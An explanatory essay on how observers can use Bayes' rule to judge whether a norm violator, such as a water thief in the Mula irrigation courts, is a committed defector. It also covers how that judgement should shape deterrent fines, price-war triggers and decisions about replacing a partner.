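# How punishment depends on whether a norm violator is judged to be a committed defector

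## Committed defectors, conditional cooperators and what a violation reveals

A norm of cooperation is a shared expectation that each member of a group will give something up for the good of the rest, such as by paying into a common fund or leaving other people's water alone. When someone breaks such a norm, witnesses have to decide how to treat that person from then on. Game theorists study this as a problem of inference. The same violation can come from someone who cheats at every opportunity or from someone who nearly always cooperates but had a bad week, and it seems wrong to treat the two alike.

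Farmers in Mula, in the dry south-east of Spain, had to make this judgement in court. They bought irrigation water at a public auction for a set day and time. A farmer who had bought none could still open the canal gate beside the plot and take water that someone else had paid for. Theft was easy to detect because it left a field flooded when there had been no rain and no recorded purchase. Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2019), in *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, studied the trials held between 1851 and 1948. Farmers took turns as judge and could set any fine up to 25 pesetas, about a week's wage. The average fine was 5 pesetas, about a day's wage. For the same offence, they fined repeat offenders more heavily than first offenders.

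Donna and Espín-Sánchez explain the pattern by distinguishing temporary need from lasting greed. A farmer may need water this month because money has run out and the fruit trees are dying, but a greedy farmer will still be greedy next year. A second theft therefore makes greed the more likely explanation.

Many irrigation schemes have no such court. In the Lurin Sayoc system in Peru, which the SES Library describes, farmers take water in turns, and whoever has the turn must also guard it against theft, because the municipal authorities do not punish thieves. That leaves the neighbours with informal sanctions. (A sanction here means any cost that others put on a violator, whether disapproval, withheld cooperation, a fine or exclusion.)

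### The prisoner's dilemma and three kinds of player

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two prisoners separately, and each can deny the crime or confess. McAdams and Rasmusen (2004), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, a survey of the field, give these prison terms:

| | Column denies | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row denies** | 1 year each | Row 10 years, Column 0 |
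| **Row confesses** | Row 0 years, Column 10 | 8 years each |

Denying is the cooperative move, since it helps the other prisoner, and confessing is defection. If Column denies, Row goes free by confessing instead of serving one year. If Column confesses, Row serves eight years instead of ten by confessing too. So Row does better to confess whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column. Both then serve eight years, when they could have served one year each by denying. On a canal, the cooperative move is to leave the gate shut. Each farmer gains by opening their own gate, but all of them lose if everyone does.

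Selfish people who play the game only once defect. Real groups play it repeatedly, and their members differ. A *committed defector* breaks the norm at every opportunity, whatever others do. A *conditional cooperator* keeps the norm as long as others do, and breaks it only by accident, in retaliation or under unusual pressure. A *strategic player* keeps or breaks the norm depending on which benefits them more, counting future consequences.

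Strategic players are the hardest to classify, because their conduct depends on the stakes. With the prison terms above, confessing against a partner who denies saves a player one year today. If the partner responds by confessing in every later round, the player serves seven extra years each time (eight instead of one). If there is no known last round, a strategic player who gives each round more than an eighth of the weight of the one before will keep denying and look just like a conditional cooperator, while one who gives it less will look like a committed defector.

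Nobody can observe a player's kind directly, and asking doesn't help, because a cheat has good reason to give the same answer as an honest person. Wendel's *Mixed Signals* describes a disposition to cooperate, in game theory's terms, as private, nonverifiable information. The philosopher David Gauthier's theory of morality required cooperators to recognise one another, and he held that they could do so "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". Wendel does not find that solution promising. Conduct is better evidence than words, but a single act is compatible with all three kinds of player. A committed defector might open the gate out of habit, a strategic player because nobody seems to be watching, and a conditional cooperator to save the trees.

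### Prior, posterior and equilibrium

Observers can estimate the probability that a person is a committed defector. Before they know anything about the person, their best estimate is the *share of defectors* in the population, written π. This is the *prior*. Once they have seen the person do something, they revise the estimate, and the revised probability is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, determines how much the estimate changes.

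A violation reveals much more about the violator when committed defectors commit it far more often than other people do than when almost anyone might. Donna and Espín-Sánchez mention an irrigation community in what is now Tanzania where, according to the anthropologist Robert Gray, water theft carried little moral stigma because people usually stole out of dire need. Neighbours there learned little about a thief's character from a theft. The share of committed defectors can therefore differ from the *violation rate*, the fraction of all observed actions that break the norm. In a bad drought, the violation rate can be high even if almost none of the people using the canal are committed defectors.

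An *equilibrium* is a state in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour, given what the others do and believe. McAdams and Rasmusen illustrate all three ideas with an example from the labour market. Ninety per cent of workers are steady and ten per cent are wild, and a wild worker produces *y* less than a steady one. Employers can see who is married but not who is wild. Steady workers like being married, while a wild worker would find marriage a burden equivalent to losing *z* in wages. Employers pay married workers *y* more than single ones. If *z* is greater than *y*, the higher wage isn't enough to make a wild worker marry. So the steady workers marry, the wild ones stay single, and employers have no reason to change what they pay. The prior probability that a worker is wild is 10 per cent. The posterior is zero for a married worker and 100 per cent for a single one.

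If the government subsidises marriage generously enough that wild workers marry too, an employer can no longer tell from a wedding ring whether a worker is wild, even though the ring and the workers are the same as before. What an observer can infer from an act depends on who has reason to perform it, and this can change.

### Judging the act and judging the person

We can judge an act by the harm it did and whether there was an excuse, or judge the person by what he or she is likely to do next. People often make these judgments together, but in Mula they were surprisingly separate, because a convicted farmer made two payments. The farmer paid the value of the stolen water, which settled the loss, and also paid a fine. Donna and Espín-Sánchez found no correlation between the size of the fine and the value of the water.

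The fine did vary with facts about the thief. It rose with previous convictions and was higher for defendants who bore the honorific *Don*, a mark of wealth or rank. Donna and Espín-Sánchez believe that a *Don* never needed to steal water. If so, judges could rule out need and had better grounds to suspect greed. But judges also set lower fines when the victim was a *Don*. The explanation offered is that wealthy victims had more water and lost less by the theft, which would make the lower fine a response to the act rather than to the thief.

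### Norms as signals of a good partner

In game theory, the idea that people consider what others will infer from their actions dates to the 1982 reputation models of David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, applied it to everyday norms in *Law and Social Norms* (2000).

Posner starts from the discount rate, which measures how much less someone values a gain the longer they must wait for it. Patient people have low discount rates and make better partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since they will forgo a quick gain from cheating to keep the relationship going. Posner calls them "good types" and impatient people "bad types". McAdams (2000) stresses in *Signaling Discount Rates*, a long review of Posner's book, that Posner intends no moral judgement by these labels. Both types are equally selfish and both are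 strategic players, but a bad type who is impatient enough behaves like a committed defector.

Good types are more patient than bad types, but others can't see patience directly, so good types look for ways to show it. Suppose a relationship will eventually yield a payoff of 10. A good type discounts this by 10 per cent and values it today at 9, while a bad type discounts it by 30 per cent and values it at 7. A gift that costs 8 at the outset is then worth giving only for the good type, so the recipient can tell the types apart. If shops sold only gifts costing 5 or 10, the recipient could not tell them apart, because neither type would pay 10 and both would be willing to pay 5. Either everyone would give the small gift or nobody would give anything.

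Posner argues that social norms are nothing more than the regular behaviour such signalling produces. People vote, fly flags and mind their table manners to show that they are good types. Others infer that those who don't do so have a high discount rate, and avoid dealing with them. McAdams points out that this avoidance is the only sanction the model readily explains. To account for rebukes or violence, Posner has to add that punishing is itself a signal, which catches on when a "norm entrepreneur" promotes it.

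The main objection is that many people keep norms out of habit, fairness or respect for others, not to signal patience, and some do so when no one can see. Wendel's best example is a serial novel that Stephen King published online, asking readers to pay a dollar a chapter on an honour system. More than three quarters paid for the first chapter, even though they paid in private and could not impress anyone by doing so.

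Observers can also misread what they see. Wendel's wife, no longer a practising Catholic, crosses herself by reflex when she enters a church, and a stranger might take it for devotion. A man who listens politely to a dull story may have great self-control, or he may be enjoying it. People who are reliable in one part of life may not be in another, so a faithful spouse can be a terrible business partner. McAdams adds that patience also makes people better at cheating. An impatient employee grabs cash from the till and gets caught, while a patient one may spend months working out how to embezzle without the owner noticing.

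The best reply is to drop Posner's claim about motives and keep the inference. Observers can learn from behaviour that nobody intended as a signal, provided that one kind of person engages in it more often than another. The steady workers in the marriage example would marry whatever the wage, and employers still learn from it. Wendel grants that observers draw conclusions about character from acts that weren't meant to convey any. *Law, Selfishness, and Signals (2015)* tries to save more of Posner's theory by arguing that feeling bound by norms is an evolved trait that makes people better at the signalling game. On that view, a sincere person can still send a useful signal. Ambiguity weakens evidence but doesn't make it worthless. If people fly flags for half a dozen reasons, seeing a flag should change an observer's beliefs about the person only slightly.

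This reply seems right, but it is not enough to defend signalling as a general theory of norms. McAdams notes that on Posner's model, norms should be weak in small, stable communities, because people there already know one another's characters and should have little left to signal. Social scientists have found the opposite. A rival explanation is that people keep norms because they return the cooperation they receive. McAdams and Rasmusen credit Kahan, in *Signaling or Reciprocating?*, with observing that the two are often hard to tell apart from outside.

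Little of this weakens the narrower inference from a violation to the person who committed it. McAdams argues that the most direct way to gain a reputation for keeping promises is to keep them, and that indirect signals such as expensive offices are much less effective. The same should hold for bad reputations. Stealing water is much better evidence than bad table manners that someone will steal water in the future, but it may be no evidence about that person's marriage.

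### Should the sanction follow the posterior?

If observers can estimate the probability that a violator is a committed defector, a natural proposal is that the sanction should rise with that probability. This is easiest to justify when the sanction is withholding cooperation. Refusing to deal with a committed defector prevents a loss in every later round, but if the violator is a conditional cooperator who slipped, refusal loses a good partner and may provoke retaliation from someone who would otherwise have kept cooperating. Refusal therefore makes more sense the more likely the violator is to be a committed defector.

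In that argument, a sanction is a means of *sorting*, or avoiding and removing bad partners. Sanctions also serve *deterrence*, which aims to make violations unprofitable, and the posterior may matter much less for that purpose. A committed defector, by definition, takes every chance to violate the norm and ignores the threat. Threats mostly influence strategic players, and the size of the threat has to match what they stand to gain. The rising fines in Mula are also consistent with deterrence. In Donna and Espín-Sánchez's model, a farmer who steals once can no longer steal later for only the small first fine, perhaps in a worse drought, and this loss deters theft even though the first fine is small. Higher fines for repeat offenders therefore do not by themselves show that the judges were estimating anyone's character.

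Violators may also anticipate how they will be judged. If neighbours forgive a first theft because it probably came from need, a farmer who is not in need can steal once and blame drought. Donna and Espín-Sánchez similarly argue that if fines were always mild, farmers who had suffered no setback would steal as well. Leniency then changes the mix of people who steal, much as the marriage subsidy changed the mix of people who marry, so the estimate that justified the leniency is no longer accurate.

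Observers may not reason this way. They may punish out of anger at the act, or follow a custom whose logic nobody remembers. McAdams and Rasmusen remark that an employer might say married workers deserve or need the higher wage, and still pay exactly the wage that the inference implies. Punishment in the irrigation community of medieval Castellón, also in Mediterranean Spain, fits the inference less well. The historian Thomas Glick found that none of the people who stole water there several times in one year received a large punishment, and he found no link between a thief's social standing and the severity of the penalty. Theft was more common in Castellón than in Mula, so a repeat conviction may have been weaker evidence of greed. Alternatively, the judges may have set penalties for the act of theft, with little interest in what kind of person had committed it.

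## How to estimate the probability that a violator is a committed defector

An observer can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a violator is a committed defector from three numbers: the share of committed defectors in the population (π), the probability that a committed defector commits this violation in a fixed period (d), and the probability that a conditional cooperator does (c).

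Suppose that 100 farmers share a canal. Twenty are committed defectors and the other 80 are conditional cooperators. In a given month, 80 per cent of the committed defectors steal water, and so do 10 per cent of the conditional cooperators. That makes 16 thieves of one kind and 8 of the other. A neighbour who knows nothing about a thief except the theft should therefore put the probability that the thief is a committed defector at 16/24, or about 0.67. In symbols:

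posterior = πd / (πd + (1 − π)c)

The top line counts the violators who are committed defectors, and the bottom line counts all violators.

The same calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the prior odds are π/(1 − π). Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, d/c, gives the posterior odds. In the canal example, the prior odds are 0.20/0.80, or one to four. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8, so the posterior odds are two to one, which is again a probability of about 0.67.

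The table keeps d at 0.8 and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of defectors (π) | Posterior if c = 0.1 | Posterior if c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

When only one farmer in twenty is a committed defector, a theft makes it six times as likely as before that the thief is one. The thief is still probably a conditional cooperator, because conditional cooperators are so numerous that their occasional thefts outnumber the habitual thefts of committed defectors.

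The formula leaves out strategic players, which matters unless there are few of them or they behave like one of the other two kinds. Suppose that 20 of the 80 conditional cooperators were strategic players. If theft went unpunished and 16 of them stole, there would be 38 thieves and the posterior would fall to 0.42. If a heavy and certain fine deterred all 20 from stealing, there would be 22 thieves and the posterior would rise to 0.73. Stealing despite a heavy fine is therefore better evidence of committed defection than stealing when theft goes unpunished.

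### Why conditional cooperators break the norm

A committed defector takes every opportunity by definition, but d is set at 0.8 rather than 1 because there isn't always an opportunity. The canal may be dry, or a neighbour may be sitting beside the gate. If both kinds of farmer get the same opportunities, the frequency of those opportunities doesn't affect the likelihood ratio. Suppose a chance to steal arises in 80 per cent of months, and a conditional cooperator takes one chance in eight. Then d is 0.8 and c is 0.1, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If better guarding halves the number of chances, d falls to 0.4 and c to 0.05, but the ratio is still 8.

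This is why c usually matters most. With π at 0.20, d at 0.8 and c at 0.1, the posterior is 0.67. Raising d to 1 increases it only to 0.71, whereas raising c to 0.4 instead cuts it to 0.33. An observer who wants a better estimate should focus on finding out how often an ordinary cooperative person would have done the same thing in the same position.

The value of c depends on why conditional cooperators break the norm. Suppose that out of every 100 of them, four steal in a normal month because they are in need, three by mistake, two in retaliation and one because they don't know the rule, so c is 0.1. If a drought raises the number who steal out of need from four to 34, c rises to 0.4. If the thief plainly had plenty of water and money, need can't explain the theft, so c falls to 0.06 and the posterior rises to 0.77. The judges in Mula may have reasoned like this when they fined a wealthy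 *Don* more than a poor farmer.

Mistakes of this kind are execution errors, as when a farmer means to close the gate but it doesn't latch. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how common they are. In a public goods game, each player divides some tokens between a private account and a common pot, which the experimenter tops up and shares out equally. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite an estimate by Bardsley that players initially make random errors 18.5 per cent of the time, and that the rate falls with experience. That figure would be the wrong value for c, because a random choice can also be generous, but the decline suggests that observers should set c higher for beginners.

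A violation can be almost worthless as evidence of committed defection when it is retaliation. If a neighbour has been stealing from a farmer all summer, a conditional cooperator in the farmer's position might take the neighbour's water nearly as often as a committed defector would. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the posterior stays close to the prior. In the ten-round games that Hausladen and colleagues analysed, one group of players began by contributing nearly everything and then abruptly stopped for good, each at a different point. Anyone who started watching after the switch would have seen only free riding. The researchers compare this pattern to a "grim trigger", the strategy of cooperating until someone cheats and never cooperating again.

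Some people in the same data are harder to classify. Hausladen and colleagues label 21.4 per cent of their 2,938 participants "switchers", who moved between cooperating and defecting with close to an even chance of changing each round and responded little to what others contributed. Switchers made up 41 per cent of players in seven-round games, 10 per cent in twenty-round games and none in thirty-round games. The researchers suggest that switchers were trying things out. If so, a single defection by a newcomer is weak evidence of what that person will do next, and being patient may do little harm.

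Ignorance of the rule is the easiest cause to check. Somebody who has just moved from a district where water is free may open a gate without knowing that anyone has paid for the water. Once a neighbour has explained the auction, ignorance no longer contributes to c, so opening a gate becomes stronger evidence that the person is a committed defector.

In practice, people tend to make too little allowance for circumstances, which psychologists call correspondence bias. *Confusing Context with Character* (Han, Liu and Loewenstein, 2022) reports an online experiment that measured this bias. Each subject first decided how much of $2.00 to give to another person, then played one of two randomly assigned games. One was a prisoner's dilemma, and in the other, cooperating paid better whatever the partner did. Afterwards, each subject saw how one player from each game had acted and chose which of those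 two players' earlier gifts to receive.

Since chance decided who played which game, the players of the two games were equally generous on average. A subject who reasoned by Bayes' rule would, on average, have paid nothing extra for the gift of someone from the easy game. Subjects were willing to pay 11.67 cents extra. The premium shrank when they had played both games themselves, and it fell to 2 cents, too little to distinguish from zero, when they also learned how each person had acted in both games. The bias is modest, about 6 per cent of the sum at stake, but the same mistake on the canal would be to leave c at 0.1 during a drought. Checking what a thief did in wetter years, and what other people did in this one, before judging the thief should reduce the bias there too.

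### Whether the violation happened at all

So far the theft has been certain. Often, though, an observer has only a report, and an error in that report is called an observation error. An execution error, such as failing to latch a gate, still causes somebody to lose water, but a mistaken report may be about a farmer who never touched the gate.

Among 1,000 farmers with the same mix as before, 240 steal and 760 do not. Suppose witnesses report every theft but also wrongly accuse 10 per cent of the innocent, which adds 76 people. Of the 316 accused, 240 stole, so the probability that an accused farmer stole is 0.76. The accused include 160 committed defectors who stole and four who did not steal that month but were wrongly accused. The probability that an accused farmer is a committed defector is therefore 164/316, or about 0.52, compared with 0.67 for a proven thief.

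The probability that someone committed a violation should be estimated separately from the probability that a violator is a committed defector, because the two questions call for different evidence and their answers have different consequences. A flooded field helps to establish that someone took water, but not why. Dying fruit trees may explain a theft, but they don't prove that one occurred. A farmer who took the water by accident still owes its value to the person who paid for it, while a farmer who was wrongly accused owes nothing, even if he would have stolen the water given the chance.

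### Where a prior can come from

People who have shared a canal for twenty years can estimate π from how many of their neighbours turned out to steal whenever they could. Observers without such a history need an estimate from elsewhere, and laboratory experiments are the obvious source.

The standard test comes from Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr's *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), in which 44 students in Zurich played a public goods game in groups of four. Each member received 20 tokens. Every token put in the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. Each student made an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do, and also filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. A random draw picked one member of each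 group whose table would count, so any entry could cost real money. They played only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

Fischbacher and colleagues classed half the students as conditional cooperators because they gave more when others gave more. Most of these students gave somewhat less than others did, and only four matched others exactly. Thirteen students, about 30 per cent, were classed as free riders because they gave nothing however much others gave. Another six matched others up to about half the tokens, then gave less as others gave more.

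Researchers have since repeated the test many times. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and applied the same definitions to all of them. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern, and very few people gave a fixed positive amount regardless of what others did. The table compares their pooled shares, as Hausladen and colleagues report them, with shares from other samples. These include an experiment with 144 participants in Jena, Germany (Kirchkamp and Mill, 2018, *Conditional Cooperation and the Effect of Punishment*) and a set of public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages (*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, 2025).

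| Sample | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, Fischbacher and colleagues | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Pooled replications, Thöni and Volk | 61.3% | 19.2% | 19.5% |
| Jena, Kirchkamp and Mill | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Honduras, *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* | 48.4% | 8.5% | 43.1% |

Conditional cooperators are the largest group in every sample, but the share of free riders, which matters more for choosing π, varies more than threefold. Herrmann and Thöni had already found signs of this variation in a 2009 replication in Russia. Their subjects included about as many conditional cooperators as the Swiss subjects, but a different mix of other types, according to the finding quoted in FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

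Free riders may include strategic players as well as committed defectors, so even a precise figure for free riders would not be a figure for committed defectors. A strategic player gains nothing by contributing in a single anonymous game and should also enter zero in every row, but might cooperate for years with a neighbour who can retaliate. The Zurich free riders were not entirely consistent either, since they gave 2.0 tokens on average in their ordinary contribution, and someone who defects at every opportunity would have given none.

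Free riding in one task may not carry over to another. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* found that people who failed to contribute did not also leave punishment to others. Kirchkamp and Mill conclude that the threat of punishment itself makes free riding more likely, so a person's type depends partly on the rules. The evidence for this is thin. Five of the 48 people under threat were free riders, compared with four of the 48 who played without punishment, and the conclusion rests on a statistical model of their individual choices.

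The other column is also open to doubt. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) argues that some apparent conditional cooperators may have misunderstood the game. All the students in Zurich answered ten test questions correctly before they began, which makes serious misunderstanding less likely there but doesn't rule it out.

It seems best to treat the share of free riders as an upper bound on π. A committed defector should enter zero in every row, so the free riders include nearly all the committed defectors and an unknown number of strategic players. The pooled figures put π at no more than about 0.20, the middle value in the running example, and it could easily be 0.05.

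The ceiling applies only to the population it was estimated from. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), people in 125 countries faced the same choice between cooperating with a stranger and keeping more money. The share who cooperated ranged from 28 to 92 per cent across countries. A prior from Zurich students could be badly wrong for people who share a canal in Peru, and a national average could be wrong for one village.

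### Mistakes in the calculation

Many people ignore the prior altogether. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested this with a problem equivalent to diagnosing a disease. Fifteen per cent of people have the disease, and a test is right 80 per cent of the time for both the sick and the healthy, so a person who tests positive has a 41 per cent chance of being ill. More than half of the subjects' first answers were consistent with ignoring the 15 per cent completely, which gives an answer of 80 per cent. The average answer started at 64 per cent and fell only to 54 after 200 rounds, even though subjects learned the truth after each one.

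Subjects did better when the experimenters withheld the 15 and 80 per cent figures and left them to learn from the outcomes alone. Their average after 200 rounds was 46. Esponda and colleagues attribute much of the difference to misplaced confidence. When they told subjects who had the figures that their first answer was wrong, the final average was 43. Neighbours on a canal are worse placed than any of these subjects, because they may never find out for certain what kind of person a thief was.

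Ignoring the prior amounts to setting it at 0.50. In the running example, if the true share of defectors is 0.05, someone who makes this mistake will calculate a posterior of 0.89 instead of 0.30, and will treat a violator who is probably a conditional cooperator as very likely a committed defector.

Another mistake is to use the violation rate as the prior. In a drought with c at 0.4, 16 of the 20 committed defectors steal, and so do 32 of the 80 conditional cooperators. The violation rate is then 48 per cent, but the share of defectors is still 20 per cent. An observer who uses 0.48 as the prior gets a posterior of 0.65, nearly double the correct 0.33, because the higher prior counts the drought against the thief even though c already accounts for it.

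*Homo cooperans* (2026) reports the largest survey of cooperation, an experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries. According to the University of Bonn's press release about the study, *Most people cooperate* (2026), each person could take $100, or accept $70 and trigger a $400 climate donation if an unknown partner did likewise. Thirty-one per cent took the $100. The share of committed defectors is smaller than that, because some of these people must have been conditional cooperators who expected their partner to refuse and didn't want to give up $30 for nothing. People who expected cooperation were much more likely to cooperate themselves, and people in nearly every country were pessimistic about others.

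The violation rate is still useful if the observer knows d and c. Writing v for the violation rate and solving for the share of defectors gives:

π = (v − c) / (d − c)

In the drought this is (0.48 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4), which gives the correct value of 0.20. The method's accuracy depends on the estimate of c. An observer who overlooked the drought and left c at 0.1 would calculate that 54 per cent of the farmers were committed defectors. If the observer then used the same wrong c to judge a thief, the posterior would be 0.90 instead of the true value of 0.33.

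Gossip leads to a different mistake, which is counting one theft as two. Suppose a farmer hears about a theft from two neighbours who both got the story from the same witness. If he counts it as two thefts, he multiplies the prior odds by 64 (8 twice) instead of by 8. With π at 0.20 the posterior is then 0.94 instead of 0.67, and with π at 0.05 it is 0.77 instead of 0.30. Economists call this correlation neglect, and Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022), in slides for *Mental Models and Learning*, list it among the documented biases, citing Enke and Zimmermann.

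Two independent witnesses to a theft increase confidence that it happened. Once that is settled, more witnesses to the same theft should not change anyone's view of the thief's character. A second theft on another day is new evidence about character, though it is weaker if the same drought led to both thefts.

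## How to choose a sanction that fits the probability

A farmer who sees a 0.67 probability that a water thief is a committed defector could demand a fine, stop sharing guard duty with the thief or damage the thief's crops. The probability can matter a great deal to this choice or hardly at all, depending on what the farmer wants the sanction to achieve.

### Sorting depends on the posterior, but deterrence does not

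Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, asks how strong the evidence should be before an authority acts, and finds that the answer depends on the purpose. An agency that licenses drivers or approves drugs controls what happens next. It should refuse permission when

posterior odds of harm > loss from refusing a harmless applicant / gain from refusing a harmful one

Avoiding a bad partner is the same kind of decision, so it depends on how common defectors are as well as on the evidence about the person.

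A court that fines thieves to discourage theft cannot undo the theft it is judging. It has to think about people who might steal later. Suppose the court begins to convict on slightly weaker evidence. Some farmers who would have stolen now hold back. Some honest farmers may hold back too, perhaps by not watering on their own turn in case someone accuses them. Kaplow calls this chilling. The court should keep accepting weaker evidence until the harm from chilling outweighs the benefit from deterrence, so it should convict when

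likelihood ratio > (honest acts chilled × loss from each) / (thefts deterred × gain from each)

where both numbers of acts are for a small increase in the chance of conviction.

This rule does not include the share of defectors, because a farmer who is thinking of stealing already knows his own intentions. He needs to know how likely a fine is if he steals and if he doesn't, which depends on the evidence each act leaves. The make-up of the population can still matter indirectly, as Kaplow acknowledges. For example, a fine would deter nobody on a canal with no strategic players.

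The size of a deterrent fine does not depend on the posterior either. To make theft unprofitable for a strategic player, it must satisfy

fine × (chance that a thief pays it − chance that an innocent farmer pays it) ≥ gain from the theft

If the stolen water is worth 4 pesetas, and a thief has a 50 per cent chance of paying the fine and an innocent farmer a 10 per cent chance, the fine must be at least 10 pesetas to deter theft. This minimum is the same whether the posterior for a typical thief is 0.30 or 0.89. False convictions raise the necessary fine because a farmer who doesn't steal may still be fined.

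Deterrence becomes difficult when witnesses miss most thefts. If they notice one in fifty, the fine must be 200 pesetas, eight times the maximum in Mula, even without false convictions. Sorting can still be useful then. Incapacitation means stopping someone from offending again, usually by imprisonment. In *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, Shavell (2015) argues that it may bring benefits however low the probability of a sanction is. Permanently locking a thieving farmer's gate prevents that farmer's future thefts, even if most other thieves go unnoticed.

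### Punishing when everyone knows that nobody cheated

In a cartel, firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but each can gain by secretly producing more. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose members can see the market price but not one another's output. A low price might mean that a firm overproduced, or only that demand was weak.

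The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all abandon the agreement for a fixed period, and each produces whatever is most profitable for itself given what the others produce. The result is a price war. When the period ends, they go back to restricting output.

A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose a price war costs each firm 40 in lost profit, and there is a 2.5 per cent chance each week that weak demand alone will set one off. A firm that overproduces earns an extra 2 that week but raises the chance of a price war to 10 per cent. The extra 7.5 percentage points cost it 3 on average, so overproducing does not pay. No firm cheats, and every firm can work out that the others don't either. When the price falls below the trigger, the firms therefore start a price war even though they know that demand was weak and the posterior probability that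 anyone cheated is zero.

The firms have reason to punish low prices even when they believe one another innocent. If they overlooked low prices whenever they believed this, they would overlook all of them. Overproducing would then bring an extra 2 at no risk, and the belief in everyone's innocence would soon be false. Once a price war has begun, no firm gains by sitting it out, because its wartime output is already its most profitable response to what the others are producing.

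Green and Porter think American rail freight in the 1880s worked roughly like this. Their example uses weekly prices, a 2.5 per cent chance of a price war starting in any normal week, and wars that last ten weeks. They report that Porter's estimates for the railways are close to these figures, which imply about one price war a year and an industry at war a fifth of the time.

The cartel is an extreme case because the firms cannot tell who overproduced and could not punish that firm alone if they knew. Neighbours on a canal can often identify the thief and spare everyone else. But part of the argument still applies to them. Excusing every farmer with a believable story would encourage false ones, so the neighbours may have to penalise even a farmer whom everyone believes.

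Softening the punishment but using it more often is usually a mistake, as Pearce explains in a 1992 passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). Punishing after a wider range of signals means acting on evidence that is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. Suppose the cartel raised its trigger price, so that a price war followed 15 per cent of the time when nobody cheated and 30 per cent when somebody did. A war costing 20 would then be enough to keep the average loss from cheating at 3. But the expected weekly cost of undeserved wars would rise from 1 (2.5 per cent of 40) to 3 (15 per cent of 20). For deterrence, it is better to punish rarely and heavily, on the evidence with the highest likelihood ratio, than to scale the punishment to the degree of suspicion.

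Groups usually want both to deter future thieves and to avoid the ones they already have. Kaplow notes that they then have to combine the analyses of deterrence and avoidance. One practical way is to set a fine large enough to deter the act, and have people decide whether to keep dealing with the thief based on the posterior probability that the thief is a committed defector. The two sanctions are not fully separate, since the prospect of losing partners also deters theft.

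### When to replace a partner

Suppose two farmers guard each other's water for a season. A partner who is a conditional cooperator is worth *b* to the other farmer, and a partner who is a committed defector costs him *h*. Ending the arrangement and finding a random newcomer costs *k*. If *p* is the posterior for the present partner, the two options are worth

keeping the partner: (1 − p)b − ph

replacing the partner: (1 − π)b − πh − k

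Replacing the partner is better when the second expression is larger than the first, which simplifies to

p − π > k / (b + h)

The left side is how much more likely the partner is than a stranger to be a committed defector. The right side is the loss from switching partners divided by the difference between having a good partner and a bad one.

If *b* = 6, *h* = 4 and *k* = 2, then *k*/(*b* + *h*) = 0.20. With π = 0.20, the farmer should replace any partner whose posterior is above 0.40. The table applies this threshold to a theft in a normal month and a theft in a drought, using the posteriors from the running example.

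| | Theft in a normal month | Theft in a drought |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Value of keeping the thief as a partner | −0.67 | 2.67 |
| Value of a random newcomer, after the cost of switching | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The farmer should drop the first thief and keep the second, who stole during a drought. The second thief is more likely than a stranger to be a committed defector, but not by enough to make switching worthwhile.

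The best cut-off depends on how much the farmer loses by switching partners, so it isn't always 0.50. In this example, a partner with a posterior of 0.45 is probably a conditional cooperator, but the farmer still does better with a newcomer. If switching partners cost 5 instead of 2, the cut-off would be 0.70, and a partner who was probably a committed defector could be worth keeping. Courts use a similar more-likely-than-not standard in most civil cases, and Kaplow objects that it ignores the consequences of being wrong.

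If there is no newcomer and guarding alone is worth nothing to the farmer, he should end the partnership when *p* is above b/(b + h), which is 0.60 here. This is Kaplow's rule for licences, with *b* as the loss and *h* as the gain. When a bad partner could do enormous damage, the cut-off falls close to zero. If the partner would hold the only key to the reservoir and *h* is 94, nobody with a posterior above 0.06 should have the job. With π at 0.20, that rules out every stranger, including those who have done nothing wrong. Kaplow makes the same point about nuclear power plants, where even a small probability of disaster may justify refusing a licence.

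The value of π should describe the people actually available, since the cut-off changes with it. Farmers looking for a partner mid-season may be looking because somebody else just dropped them. If 40 per cent of them are committed defectors, the cut-off in the example rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The calculation also assumes each person's behaviour is fixed, so it is least reliable when the partner is a strategic player who would behave well after a warning.

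### Withholding help or doing harm

A farmer acting against a thief can stop helping, for example by no longer guarding the thief's water, or can accept a loss to harm the thief. *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) compares these two options in a model of a large population where people meet in random pairs. One person in each pair can help the other, do nothing, or accept a loss to harm the other. Everyone else then gives that person a good or bad reputation, which they all agree on but which is sometimes wrong.

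Ohtsuki and colleagues checked all 576 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging others. Two rules for acting can keep cooperation stable. Under both, people help anyone with a good reputation. Under one, they refuse to help those with a bad reputation, and under the other, they accept a loss to harm them. Refusal works only if observers distinguish it from selfishness, so that people lose their good reputation for refusing to help someone with a good reputation but not for refusing to help someone with a bad one.

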